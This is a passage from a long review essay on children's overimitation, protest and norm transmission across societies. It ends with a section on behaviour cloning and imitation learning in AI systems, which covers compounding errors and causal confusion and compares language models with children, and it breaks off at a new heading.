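The drop in criticism is more informative than the drop in copying. A child might avoid breaking things for fear of getting into trouble, but that fear wouldn't give the child a reason to excuse someone else from the rule. The children seem to have thought the damage also changed what other people ought to do.

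Children may care more about harm to another person than about a loss to themselves. In the 2022 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, San and Western children kept tapping the cube even though following the whole routine left them with fewer toys. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. A direct test would use one routine and vary only whether copying it harms the copier or someone else.

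### The ritual stance

Outside the laboratory, adults often perform a convention without saying that it is one, so children need another way to recognise it. One proposal is that children can take an *instrumental stance*, treating an action as a means to a result and trying to work out how it helps, or a *ritual stance*, treating it as something people do in a set way and not expecting to find out how it works. A child is likely to take the instrumental stance when someone lights a candle during a power cut, and the ritual stance when someone lights a candle, bows to it three times and blows it out.

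Three features of an action are supposed to encourage the ritual stance:

- it has no visible result
- the person repeats it for no obvious reason
- several people do it in the same way.

Keupp and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Herrmann and colleagues on the effect of watching several people act. More faithful copying went together with more conventional explanations, in which children described their actions as the way things are done. But the joint demonstrations by Rizvanović and colleagues showed that adding people doesn't always have that effect.

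Repetition may also lead children to copy faithfully for a simpler reason that doesn't involve a norm. *The role of context in “overimitation”* argues that repeated, inefficient movements lead children to think that the movement itself is the goal. For example, a dancer's spin has no further goal, so a child who wants to do the same dance will spin too. This explanation fits an experiment by Elsner and Pfeifer (2012), in which preschoolers copied identical movements differently depending on whether there was an obvious external goal.

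Protest could help show whether children see a useless action as a goal or as a rule. A child who thinks the adult was waving her hand for its own sake has no reason to correct a puppet that doesn't wave. An experimenter could vary how often the adult repeats a useless action, without naming the routine, and see whether protest rises along with copying. If only copying rises, repetition probably makes the action look like a goal but not a rule.

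Real rituals don't always fit one stance. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of the cargo cults that spread through parts of Melanesia under European colonial rule. Members built wooden aeroplanes and drilled with wooden bayonets, copying European practices whose purpose was unclear to them. The drills had the set form of a ritual, but members said they hoped the copying would persuade their ancestors to send them goods.

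In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022) propose the bifocal stance theory to explain how cultures can keep some practices stable while changing others. People who take an instrumental stance towards a practice feel free to alter it, while people who take a ritual stance copy it closely. Over many generations, this could allow fishing hooks to improve while the words of a wedding vow stay almost the same.

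The main rivals are by-product accounts, which treat faithful copying as a side effect of how people learn what actions do and divide what they see into parts. Like these accounts, the normative account of Keupp and colleagues relies on a general ability to interpret actions. In their view, a child works out what the activity is, then does it, and needs no special motive for ritual. Jagiello and colleagues think the stances are motivational, so what copiers want also affects how faithfully they copy.

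Conventional framing doesn't distinguish these theories, because children learn from it what the activity is and it may also change what they want. A better experiment would change only the motive, for example by making some children more eager to belong to a group before showing all of them the same routine. If the eager children copied more faithfully, that would support the bifocal stance theory. Over and Carpenter's 2009 experiment on exclusion comes close, but its mixed score doesn't isolate overimitation.

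Like the two-process proposal, the theory needs a measure that doesn't depend on the copying it is meant to explain. Children's explanations and protests could show which stance they have taken.

### Does protest show that children see a norm?

*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much such objections can reveal about children's understanding of norms. It focuses on a method that Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues developed in 2008, which measures protest when someone breaks a constitutive rule, meaning a rule that defines an activity. Moving a bishop like a knight breaks a constitutive rule of chess, but it wrongs nobody, and nobody has a duty to play chess in the first place. A child who tells a puppet "you must do it like this" may mean only that this is how the game goes.

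Many of the children in these experiments probably saw the useless action as a rule for daxing, like a rule of a game. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) describe earlier research in which young children objected to an action that broke the rules of a game, but accepted the same action outside it. The children who let the puppet skip the useless action when it wasn't daxing made much the same distinction. A game rule is still a norm, because it is a mistake for any player to break it, but it applies only to people who are playing. The experiments suggest that children think anyone who daxes has to perform the useless action, but they don't show whether children think that anyone ought to dax.

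Adults may also be suggesting the norm to children. Schmidt and colleagues note that nearly all earlier studies used explicitly normative language to introduce the activity, so a child who protested could have been repeating what an adult had said. Keupp and colleagues avoided telling children that the useless action was required, though using a made-up name is still a strong hint that it was. They also cite the 2011 experiment as evidence that children can pick up conventions without an adult obviously teaching them.

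The children may also have been trying to please the experimenter. During a warm-up, the puppet deliberately made mistakes, such as forcing a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, so that children would get used to correcting it. In the 2013 study, the experimenter also kept asking whether the puppet had played correctly. Keupp and colleagues think this may be one reason children protested more than in the 2015 study, when nobody asked. The experimenter turned away and pretended to write while the puppet played, but she was still in the room.

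Children's eagerness to please doesn't easily explain why the puppet's announcement mattered, since the warm-up and the experimenter were the same in both conditions. For that explanation to work, children would have to think that the experimenter cared about the useless action only when someone was daxing. Keupp and colleagues accept that children's wish to please could be this sensitive to what the adult wants, and concede that their 2015 data can't conclusively decide between the affiliation and norm explanations.

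One proposed experiment would test whether children copy a useless action to please someone or to follow a norm. The task would call for the whole routine, including the useless action, but someone the child wants to get on with would go straight for the result. A child who mainly wants to please that person should leave out the useless action, while a child who is following a norm should still perform it.

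It is also uncertain whether children treat puppets like people. *Children over‐imitate adults and peers more than puppets* (Stengelin, Ball and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding from a study of 72 German children aged about four and a half to six and a half. A child may feel freer to correct a puppet than a person, which would inflate the protest rate, or may care less about what a puppet does, which would lower it. Replacing the puppet with another child would show which is true, provided that the second child could act the part convincingly.

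## Does copying explain how norms are passed on in different societies?

Many researchers think that faithful copying keeps cultures going. Customs with no visible purpose last only if newcomers learn them from other people, and a child who copies useless actions, such as taps, should copy these customs too. Stengelin and colleagues attribute versions of this argument to Cristine Legare and Mark Nielsen, but note that it lacked direct evidence.

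### How long a copied custom lasts

Suppose that in each generation, one person learns a custom from one person in the generation before. If each learner picks it up with probability *f*, the custom survives *n* generations with probability *f*ⁿ. At 90 per cent fidelity, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and a roughly even chance of surviving seven. At 99 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and an even chance of surviving 69. Raising fidelity from 90 to 99 per cent therefore makes a custom last about ten times as long, which is why a habit of copying everything could matter so much.

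But this calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real community. Children usually see many people follow a custom, not just one. Suppose each child watches three randomly chosen adults and does what most of them do, still with a 10 per cent chance of failing to pick the custom up. If a share *p* of adults follow it, the share of the next generation who follow it is

0.9 × (3*p*² − 2*p*³)

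where the part in brackets is the probability that at least two of the three adults follow the custom. If everyone follows it at the start, about 84 per cent still do after ten generations, and the share then settles at 83 per cent instead of shrinking to nothing. These children are no better at copying than before. They just have more people to copy. The custom is still vulnerable, though, because it dies out if the share ever falls below two thirds.

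Correction also helps. If children copy a custom 90 per cent of the time and adults correct nine out of ten omissions, fidelity rises to 99 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). Even children who copy it only half the time reach 99 per cent if adults correct 98 per cent of their omissions. A community could therefore maintain a custom through strict correction despite poor copying, or through excellent copying alone, so the custom's survival does not show how it was maintained.

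The calculation also uses a fixed value for fidelity, but fidelity depends on who is demonstrating and how long ago the learner watched. For example, people in Fiji and Peru dropped some useless actions within a month.

### Do overimitators pass on more?

If overimitation spreads them, conventions should spread better among children who overimitate than among those who don't. Stengelin and colleagues tested this with the German five-year-olds they had screened, comparing 32 who always overimitated with 32 who never did.

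Each child watched a video of an adult explaining a game that had no winner, prize or end. In one game, the player put a blue stick into a green wheel and pushed the wheel around the lines on a board, always in the same direction. The player had to say "Pit" when passing a blue wooden block. After a full lap, the player swapped the blue stick for a red one and went round again. The child then received the five objects from the video and five others, and could play however they liked. Afterwards, the experimenter asked the child to record a video explaining the game to a child at another kindergarten.

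About three months later, on average, the same children watched one of these home-made videos, recorded by a child from their own group, about the game they had not yet played. They then tried the game and recorded their own video. Each time a child played or explained a game, the researchers awarded up to 11 points for matching the adult's original rules and choice of objects.

The average score fell from 7.8 in the first phase to 6.7 in the second, as children lost or changed some of the details. The overimitators scored no better than the others (p = .84). The researchers had predicted that overimitators would be better at both playing and explaining, and that their lead would grow in the second phase. An experiment with 32 children in each group could miss a moderate difference, but these results show no sign of one.

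The results fit two other predictions better. The overimitators used more normative language in their videos, and in the first phase they made fewer changes of their own to the games. In the second phase, when the children were learning from other children, the overimitators no longer made fewer changes.

The language result is hard to reconcile with other counts in the paper. German speakers often state rules with the pronoun *man*, meaning "one", as in "one says 'Pit'". In the first phase, 12 non-overimitators but only five overimitators used it, and in the second phase all eight children who used it were non-overimitators. The overimitators may have preferred other normative phrases, such as "This goes here!", or the paper's labels for the two groups may be swapped. Until someone checks, the link between overimitation and normative language is doubtful.

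Stengelin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the overimitators had no advantage. Two short screening tasks may not have identified a lasting difference between the children, or the games may have given all the children the same reason to copy. With a puzzle box, a child can either just get the sticker or do what the adult did. These games had no sticker, so a child who wanted to play had little to do except copy.

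If the second explanation is right, a child who skips useless taps may learn a greeting or a dance as well as any other child. That would weaken the argument that overimitation sustains culture, since many conventions, like these games, have no goal separate from the actions themselves.

### Passing a routine from child to child

Customs also have to spread among children of the same age, but children are less willing to copy useless actions from one another than from adults. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* describes an experiment by McGuigan and Graham in which an adult showed a child how to get a reward out of a box, with some useless actions included. That child then used the box in front of a second child, and so on down chains of eight. The useless actions lasted to the end of the chain when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, three-year-olds still passed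 them on, but among five-year-olds they had disappeared by the second child.

Nielsen, Cucchiaro and Mohamedally tested whether such actions would last longer if an adult introduced them as play. The 84 children, half in Brisbane and half in Colombo, Sri Lanka, were mostly aged four or five and took part in chains of three. The adult performed three useless actions in the air around a wooden box and three that touched it, then opened the box by working its switch with an object. In ten chains, the adult did this seriously with a stick, key or teaspoon, and in another ten, playfully with a toy cow or car. In the other eight, the first child received the box without a demonstration.

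Children scored one point for each useless action and one for opening the box, up to a maximum of seven.

| Place in the chain | Playful demonstration | Serious demonstration | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 6.80 | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| Second child | 5.00 | 3.30 | 0.88 |
| Third child | 4.20 | 1.50 | 0.88 |

By the third child, the serious chains no longer differed significantly from the chains without a demonstration. Seven of the ten children at the end of the serious chains performed no useless actions.

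These scores show that a single figure for copying fidelity can be misleading. After a serious demonstration, assuming every child opened the box, the first child performed about 83 per cent of the adult's useless actions, the second about 46 per cent of the first child's, and the third about 22 per cent of the second's. If each child had copied 90 per cent, the third would have performed more than four of the six useless actions, but the actual average was about half an action. Children in these serious chains copied each other much less closely than they copied the adult, whereas in the playful chains they retained about 69 and 80 per cent of the useless actions at the two steps between children.

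The toys could explain some of this difference, because children tend to play with a toy cow or car whatever the adult does with it. None of the control children who received a toy performed the useless actions, so the toys alone did not produce them. But toys may have made children more willing to copy the actions once they had seen them. The researchers also didn't record how playfully the children behaved towards one another, so it is unclear what helped the actions persist.

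The results from Brisbane and Colombo did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that children in the two cities pass things on in the same way. Each of the two main conditions had only five chains from each city, and so only five children from each city at any given position in the chain.

Passing a custom along a chain of children is also a harder test than ordinary life, where children can watch adults as well as each other, and adults may correct them if they get a custom wrong. The experiment makes it doubtful that overimitation alone could pass a custom through a group of children, but few customs have to be passed on that way.

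### "Everyone always does it like this"

In Western experiments, children copy more closely when told that something is the way things are done. Clegg and Legare tested whether this is also true elsewhere in *A cross-cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility*. They compared 85 children in a university city in the south-western United States with 57 on Tanna, an island in the Pacific nation of Vanuatu, all aged six to eight. Parents on Tanna expect children to learn mainly by watching, and people there place strong emphasis on social conformity.

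Before making a necklace, a woman told some children, "I am going to make a necklace", and others, "Everyone always does it like this." She then made it in an odd way, stretching the string out twice before laying it down and touching each of three beads to her forehead before threading it. Afterward, the children received their own beads and string, and a coder scored how many of five features of the routine they reproduced.

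| Average score out of 5 | "I am going to make a necklace" | "Everyone always does it like this" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.19 | 3.45 |
| Vanuatu | 2.79 | 3.46 |

The conventional framing increased copying in both countries. Clegg and Legare argue that culture affects how closely children copy an instrumental task but not how closely they copy a conventional one. Ni-Vanuatu children (those from Vanuatu) did score significantly higher on the instrumental task. However, the overall scores don't establish that the effect of culture depends on the framing, because the gap between the countries did not differ significantly between the two framings (interaction p = .196).

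The forehead touches provide better evidence, and they are the part of the routine that most resembles overimitation. Among American children, 16 per cent copied all three touches under the instrumental framing and 67 per cent under the conventional one. Among Ni-Vanuatu children, the figures were 66 and 71 per cent, and here the interaction between framing and society was significant. The American children copied an apparently pointless gesture mainly when they heard that everybody did it, while most Ni-Vanuatu children copied it either way.

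One explanation is that the children on Tanna took any careful demonstration by an adult as the way things are done. Related research on adults' opinions fits with this. Ni-Vanuatu caregivers judged a child who copied the necklace routine closely to be more intelligent and better behaved than one who did not. American caregivers were more likely to pick the child who departed from the routine as the intelligent one, often because she seemed creative. But one-to-one attention from an adult was also more unusual for the Ni-Vanuatu children, which may have made them more careful. The demonstrators also differed, with trained local women on Tanna and one of the researchers in the United States.

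### Actions with no result at all

Like framing, the lack of an evident goal, which researchers call "goal demotion", should encourage the ritual stance. In a 2018 experiment, Nielsen, Tomaselli and Kapitány varied this cue among San children aged three to six in South Africa. Fong and colleagues identify them as !Xun and Khwe children from Platfontein, the community where Nielsen and Tomaselli had tested children for their 2010 paper.

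*The Role of Ritual in Children’s Acquisition of Supernatural Beliefs* (2023) reports an experiment in which an adult performed useless actions on a puzzle box and opened it. In three conditions, the box held a sticker, which the adult took out, took out and put back, or left alone. In the fourth, the box was empty. The children copied the useless actions in every condition, but did so significantly more when the box was empty.

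Like the other experiments without a goal, this result counts against the causal explanation of overimitation. It also suggests that San children, like Western children, take a missing goal as a sign that the actions themselves matter. However, an empty box, like the German games, leaves a child with nothing to do except copy. The experiment doesn't show whether the children thought other people ought to perform the actions too.

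The 2023 study measured both copying and protest in 79 children aged three to six. An adult performed either ritual-like or ordinary actions with an object and taught the children a rule about using it. The children copied an average of 3.4 ritual-like actions, compared with 1.4 ordinary ones. But children in both conditions protested about equally when someone broke the rule. Those who had seen the ritual protested more when an adult denied that the object was magical. So a ritual can make children copy more, and perhaps care more about a related belief, without making them defend the related rule more strongly.

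### Children who correct each other

If norms need enforcement as well as copying, it matters whether children outside the West enforce them. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, some large and some small. The children learned the rules of a new sorting game and then watched another child apparently break them. Using a real child instead of a puppet avoided doubts about whether children treat puppets like people.

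The children generally intervened more often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rules than when that child was following them. How often and how they intervened varied between societies. Some relied more on words, and others on gestures or physically stepping in. The other child was more likely to adopt the observer's way of sorting after an intervention, which suggests that the interventions worked, though some of the children might have changed anyway.

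In Medical Xpress' *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (2021), one of the researchers says that rural children protested at least as much as urban children. The researchers had expected less direct correction in small rural communities, where everybody knows everybody and the risk of a bad reputation might be enough to make people follow norms.

These results supply part of what the arithmetic left out. By the age of eight at the latest, children in very different places correct one another, and a child who copies badly may have several friends who will object. But the children had been taught the rules of the game, so the study doesn't show that they would insist on an action they had only seen someone perform. It also doesn't show how children learn to correct people. They might learn by watching adults and older children, in which case imitation would help maintain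 the correction that makes up for bad copying.

### Learning to share in the Congo Basin

People depend on norms about food, whereas a sorting rule is trivial. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn such norms in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo, who fish and farm. The BaYaka expect anyone who has food to share it, and others have a right to ask for some. Bandongo families treat food as their own property and have specific obligations to elders and in-laws. The two peoples also exchange meat, crops and labour.

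The researchers asked 66 adults how they had learned to share with their own people and with the other group. The table gives the most common answers.

| How adults said they had learned | Bandongo (35 adults) | BaYaka (31 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Own group: someone told them | 63% | 13% |
| Own group: observation or imitation | 23% | 77% |
| Other group: someone told them | 43% | 10% |
| Other group: observation or imitation | 34% | 71% |

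The answers suggest that neighbouring peoples can learn norms about sharing in quite different ways. One Bandongo woman recalled her father telling her off for eating everything she had cooked. A BaYaka man said he had watched how older children shared and then shared with his friends. Lew-Levy and colleagues think BaYaka norms may need less explanation because they are simpler and because more of the sharing happens in public.

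These are memories of childhood, however, and people may forget the less obvious ways others taught them. No BaYaka adult mentioned being sent to deliver food, although the researchers had seen BaYaka children carrying plates to other households every evening. The category "observation or imitation" also included cases where someone gave the learner food and the learner gave some back. Returning a favour doesn't require copying how it was done, so the 77 per cent doesn't measure how much BaYaka children imitate, let alone overimitate.

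Lew-Levy and colleagues also used an experiment to estimate the age at which children start to share as adults do. In this version of the Dictator Game, each participant either kept two sweets or kept one and gave the other to an anonymous person. Participants chose twice, once with a recipient from their own group and once with a recipient from the other group. The analysis covered 179 participants aged five and over. The researchers expected children to learn the norms for dealing with their own group first, because dealings with the other group become common only in adolescence.

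They modelled the probability that a person of age *x* shares as

*s* + (*A* − *s*) / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *a*)))

Here *s* is the rate of sharing before children have learned any norm, *A* is the adult rate, *a* is the age halfway through the change and *b* is how sharply the change happens. The change was nearly complete by an estimated age of 11 to 14 for both peoples and both kinds of recipient. The results did not support the prediction that children learn to share with their own group earlier. The paper concludes that children acquire both kinds of norm in middle childhood.

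The experiment gives little basis for a conclusion about age. The estimated starting rate was 42 per cent, and the four adult rates were between 36 and 45 per cent. If *A* is about the same as *s*, the second part of the formula is close to zero at every age, so almost any values of *a* and *b* will fit. The ranges for the completion ages therefore run from about 5 or 6 to 18 or 20.

A BaYaka adult who keeps both sweets in the game may still have learned to share. In daily life, someone nearby can ask for a portion, but nobody in the game can ask for anything. The game may therefore provide little evidence about the norms that the adults described.

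### Can people learn norms without overimitating as children?

Most of the Aka children who opened the box in Berl and Hewlett's study skipped the useless actions, yet they grow up in a society with strong norms about sharing and respect for others.

The way caregivers treat Aka children who refuse to share teaches them that sharing is expected, even if they never copy anyone's gestures. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite research in which caregivers withheld food from such children, gossiped about them, or hit or insulted them. BaYaka adults are less direct. They blame bad sharing for failed hunts, criticise selfishness in public speeches and mock it in satirical performances.

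Explicit teaching probably plays a smaller part. Boyette and Hewlett (2017), in *Autonomy, Equality, and Teaching among Aka Foragers and Ngandu Farmers*, recorded how children aged 4 to 16 learned during daily life and found that teaching was rare compared with learning by observation. Aka children received less instruction than Ngandu children, and were as likely to get instruction and negative feedback from other children as from adults. In the chain experiment, useless actions faded as one child copied another, but the experiment did not measure whether children corrected each other, as Aka children can.

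Children can also learn norms by practising them together. BaYaka children at play divide food into tiny portions and send them to one another, much as adults do with real meals. In Peru, Matsigenka children took on norms of their Mestizo neighbours through long contact with them, mostly at school.

*Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children* describes "end-state copying", in which a learner copies a finished product without seeing how it was made. For example, British children aged four and five built taller spaghetti towers after looking at one that other people had built. A child could use end-state copying to learn which pattern of beads belongs on a necklace, but not which words to say while making it.

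Hearing about a norm can be enough to change what a child does. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds at a pretend tea party chose the items they liked, then heard someone endorse different ones. They switched more often when the speaker presented the choice as what people always do than when the speaker presented it as a personal preference. Whether the speaker was an adult or a child made no difference. Even so, the children gave up their own preference only 28 per cent of the time.

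Conformity seems to become more important later. Lew-Levy and colleagues review experiments in which differences between societies in how generously children share grow from about the age of seven to ten. German children aged six to nine were also more likely to share when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished, so they must already have known that people expected them to share but did not always act on it. Western children overimitate years before these differences grow. If copying adults were enough to produce local patterns of sharing, we might expect large differences between societies at a younger age. Tomasello (2016) similarly stresses that other people press children to behave in the expected way and that children tend to go along with it, as well as trying to learn effective ways of doing things.

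The Aka may still learn some norms through overimitation, since some of the children and nearly all the adults did overimitate. An Aka child who skips unnecessary steps to get a piece of gum might still copy a dance step by step, because a dance has no separate reward to reach. Sharing is also a poor test of whether learning norms requires overimitation, because children can see what it achieves. A hungry neighbour gets to eat, and the person who shared can expect something in return, so a child can understand the point of sharing without copying exactly how an adult does it.

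Overimitation should matter more for norms whose details are arbitrary. For example, when a Bandongo gun owner hires a BaYaka hunter, the hunter's portion includes the animal's head, tail and guts. Another division could have worked, so a child can't work this one out just from knowing that people share. But the child could learn it by being told, or by watching who takes which parts home, without copying any useless movements.

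The German experiment provides more direct evidence about individual children. Children who did not overimitate learned and passed on arbitrary game rules as well as those who did, though both groups did so by imitating a demonstration. The non-overimitators managed this without the tendency to copy useless steps when a prize was available, which is what most of the cross-cultural puzzle-box studies measured.

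## What do AI systems pick up when they are trained to imitate?

Engineers also train AI systems by imitation. They collect demonstrations, such as recordings of people driving or answers people have written, and adjust a model until it reproduces them. The demonstrations usually contain more than the engineers want the model to learn, much as an adult opening a puzzle box shows a child both the useful actions and the unnecessary taps.

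### Predicting the next action

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The model takes in a situation and gives a probability to each possible next action. Training then adjusts the model so that the actions the demonstrator actually took become more probable. If the demonstrator took action *a* in situation *x*, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that action, training looks for the model with the highest value of

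Σ log π(*a* | *x*)

where Σ means adding up over every step of every demonstration. The logarithm is 0 when the model is certain of the demonstrated action and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model therefore loses little for being slightly unsure and a lot for treating a demonstrated action as nearly impossible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) writes the same objective the other way up, as a loss to be made as small as possible.

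Language models learn from text in the same way. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, then often train it further (fine-tune it) on a smaller set of example answers. Both stages can use the objective above. Many systems then go through reinforcement learning, in which people judge the outputs and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) calls large language models "efficient imitation engines" and compares them to writing, print and libraries, which also pass on what other people have worked out.

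*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, suggests that language models may need so much data because their training is closer to emulation than to imitation. GPT-3 learned from over 200 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as a typical 12-year-old has come across. The survey uses Tomasello's stricter sense of "true imitation". By the definitions used for the puzzle boxes, though, predicting the next token is closer to imitation, because the objective rewards the model for reproducing the form of the text and doesn't include what the writer was trying to achieve.

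### The puzzle box as a training problem

Suppose a model learns to open Berl and Hewlett's puzzle box by behaviour cloning from an adult's demonstration. The adult performs four useless actions (tapping each side, sliding open the top door and tapping the barrier), then opens the front door and takes the gum. The training loss has one term for each of these six actions. No term depends on whether the action helped, and the loss doesn't measure whether the model gets the gum.

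A reinforcement learner instead gets a reward for obtaining the gum. Engineers usually discount rewards, so a reward is worth less the longer it takes to get. With a discount of 0.9 per action, gum after two actions is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and gum after six is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A learner that tries both routes will therefore learn to take the short one.

The table compares three imaginary models. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the demonstrated actions it has learned and 0.01 to the others. The last column assumes the model performs only the actions it has learned. Higher is better in both columns.

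| What the model has learned | Cloning score | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| All six actions | −0.6 | 0.53 |
| Only the four useless actions | −9.6 | 0 |
| Only the two useful actions | −18.6 | 0.81 |

Under behaviour cloning, a model that taps the box and never gets the gum scores higher than one that goes straight for the gum. Making the box transparent would not change this, because the objective rewards tapping even when the model has enough information to work out that the taps do nothing.

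Reinforcement learning removes the taps only under certain conditions. Without a discount, both routes are worth the same, so training does not favor dropping the taps. A learner that starts out as a cloner may also rarely try the short route. If it goes straight to the front door once in 100 attempts, it will need about 100 attempts, on average, to discover that this works. If the adult also rewards the full routine with approval, the long route becomes better once the approval is worth more than about half as much as the gum.

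Demonstrators may also disagree. Suppose seven adults out of ten start by tapping the box and three go straight to the front door. If the model taps first with probability *p*, its average score for the first action is 0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 0.7. The best cloner therefore taps first 70 per cent of the time, reproducing the mixture instead of picking the better method. Real models do this approximately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On other kinds of request, the model then replied in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent.

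A cloner's behavior also depends on what it can observe. Tapping leaves no mark, so a cloner that sees only the current state of the box can't tell whether it has already tapped. In the demonstration, the untouched box led to three different actions: a tap on the right, a tap on the left and sliding the top door. The best the cloner can do is give each a probability of one third. Similarly, once the top door is open, it taps the barrier half the time and opens the front door half the time. It will perform four useless actions on average, but in any one attempt it may tap the sides five times or not at all, and it has only a 1 in 108 chance of reproducing the adult's routine exactly.

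### Errors that build up

A system that imitates well at each step can still do badly over a long task. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited. One mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make another. For example, a self-driving car that drifts towards the kerb may have learned only from people who stayed in the middle of the lane. Over *T* steps, the expected number of errors can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. If the learner recovered after each mistake, it would be only *T*ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the two figures are 10 and 0.1.

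*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of the square. The chance that the first mistake occurs at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1), and a learner that never recovers then gets the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps wrong. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected errors. That is about half of Ross and Bagnell's upper limit, but about 50 times as many as a learner that recovers would make.

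The 2020 paper proved that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid the problem in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do as it goes along. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) found the same pattern for discounted rewards, where the loss can grow with 1/(1 − γ)² for a discount factor γ. When γ is 0.9, this term is 100.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* is more optimistic. It shows that, for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the squared distance between the cloner's behaviour and the demonstrator's over the whole task is at most

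2 log(*M*/δ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *M* is the number of candidate models and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidates and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit is about 0.03, where 0 would mean identical behaviour. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because they start from an error rate per step, while the newer one starts from a number of complete demonstrations. Longer tasks may also need a larger set of candidate models, which would bring the length back in through *M*.

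### Misleading cues

A system trained to imitate can also reproduce the right actions while relying on the wrong cues. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then grasp the cup in every training example but miss when someone moves the bowl.

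In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan and colleagues described a problem with learning from demonstrations, which show what the expert could see and what the expert did, but not which of the things in view caused the action. In their remedy, as summarised in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learner trains models that correspond to different guesses about the causes, then tests the guesses by acting and seeing what happens. De Haan and colleagues found signs of the problem in natural settings but tested the remedy only in simpler artificial ones.

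Memory can make causal confusion worse. A puzzle-box cloner that remembers its last action no longer loses track of the taps, but the demonstrators always open the front door just after tapping the barrier. The cloner may therefore learn to treat the tap as its cue to open the door, and get stuck if the barrier is missing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a common version of this the "copycat problem". When demonstrators mostly continue what they were just doing, a model can score well by repeating the previous action, but then fail when it needs to change.

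Later researchers have tried giving the learner more information about what matters. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where human demonstrators looked to train the model to attend to the same places. Replacing imitation with a learned reward doesn't necessarily help. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study of three robot tasks in which models learned what to reward from people's preferences between examples, but still relied on misleading cues after many comparisons.

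Causal confusion differs from overimitation because the coffee robot copies useful actions but links them to the wrong cue. Lyons and colleagues' account, in which children mistake the taps for a cause, lies somewhere between the two.

### Comparing models with children

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models can do more than reproduce familiar associations. They asked people and language models how to reach a goal without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options included a plant pot, which would work; a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which wouldn't help; and an irrelevant succulent. In a second task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool, and the correct answer was the lid.

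When asked to find a substitute, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time, and 30 adults did so 96 per cent of the time. On the matching task, children scored 88 per cent and adults 85 per cent. The language models did almost as well as people at matching but much worse at finding a substitute. They tended to choose the coffee lid in both tasks.

Another set of experiments used a machine that lit up when someone put certain blocks on it. Some versions needed one block, and others needed a combination. Children as young as four worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers described the children's trials to language models, but the models struggled to work out the rule from these descriptions.

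These results are weak evidence of what imitation can produce in general. The models tested were early ones, such as GPT-3.5 and the first versions of Claude, and later models could do better on the same questions. The children could also see and handle the block machine, while the models only read about someone else's trials. Failing to think of a plant pot also doesn't show that a model copies useless actions. Yiu and colleagues mention overimitation only as a feature of children's imitation that researchers could look for in models.

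Robots face a physical version of the plant-pot problem. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested whether robots can watch a video of a person doing something and then achieve the same goal themselves. The robot's scene could match the video, have the same objects in new places, have different objects of the same kind, or require a different kind of object. In the last case, the robot might watch someone fill a cup from a teapot but have only a tap.

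The researchers trained four models on paired videos of people and robots, fine-tuned them on ten demonstrations of each new task, and had people judge the results.

| Scene | Average of four models | XSkill | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the video | 42% | 53% | 38% |
| Objects moved | 42% | 57% | 36% |
| Different objects of the same kind | 39% | 56% | 33% |
| A different kind of object | 29% | 29% | 29% |

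Zhou and colleagues describe performance as collapsing in the last row, where the goal needed a different kind of object. Most of the fall comes from one model, XSkill, which had done much better than the others until then. The other three were never very successful and declined only slightly. Without any demonstrations of the new task, the best model succeeded 13 per cent of the time in simulation and 29 per cent on a real robot.

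The hardest scenes test emulation. The results provide little evidence about overimitation, because testing that would require videos containing unnecessary actions. A robot could be bad at using a faucet in place of a teapot and still avoid pointlessly tapping the cup.

### Copying quirks along with rules

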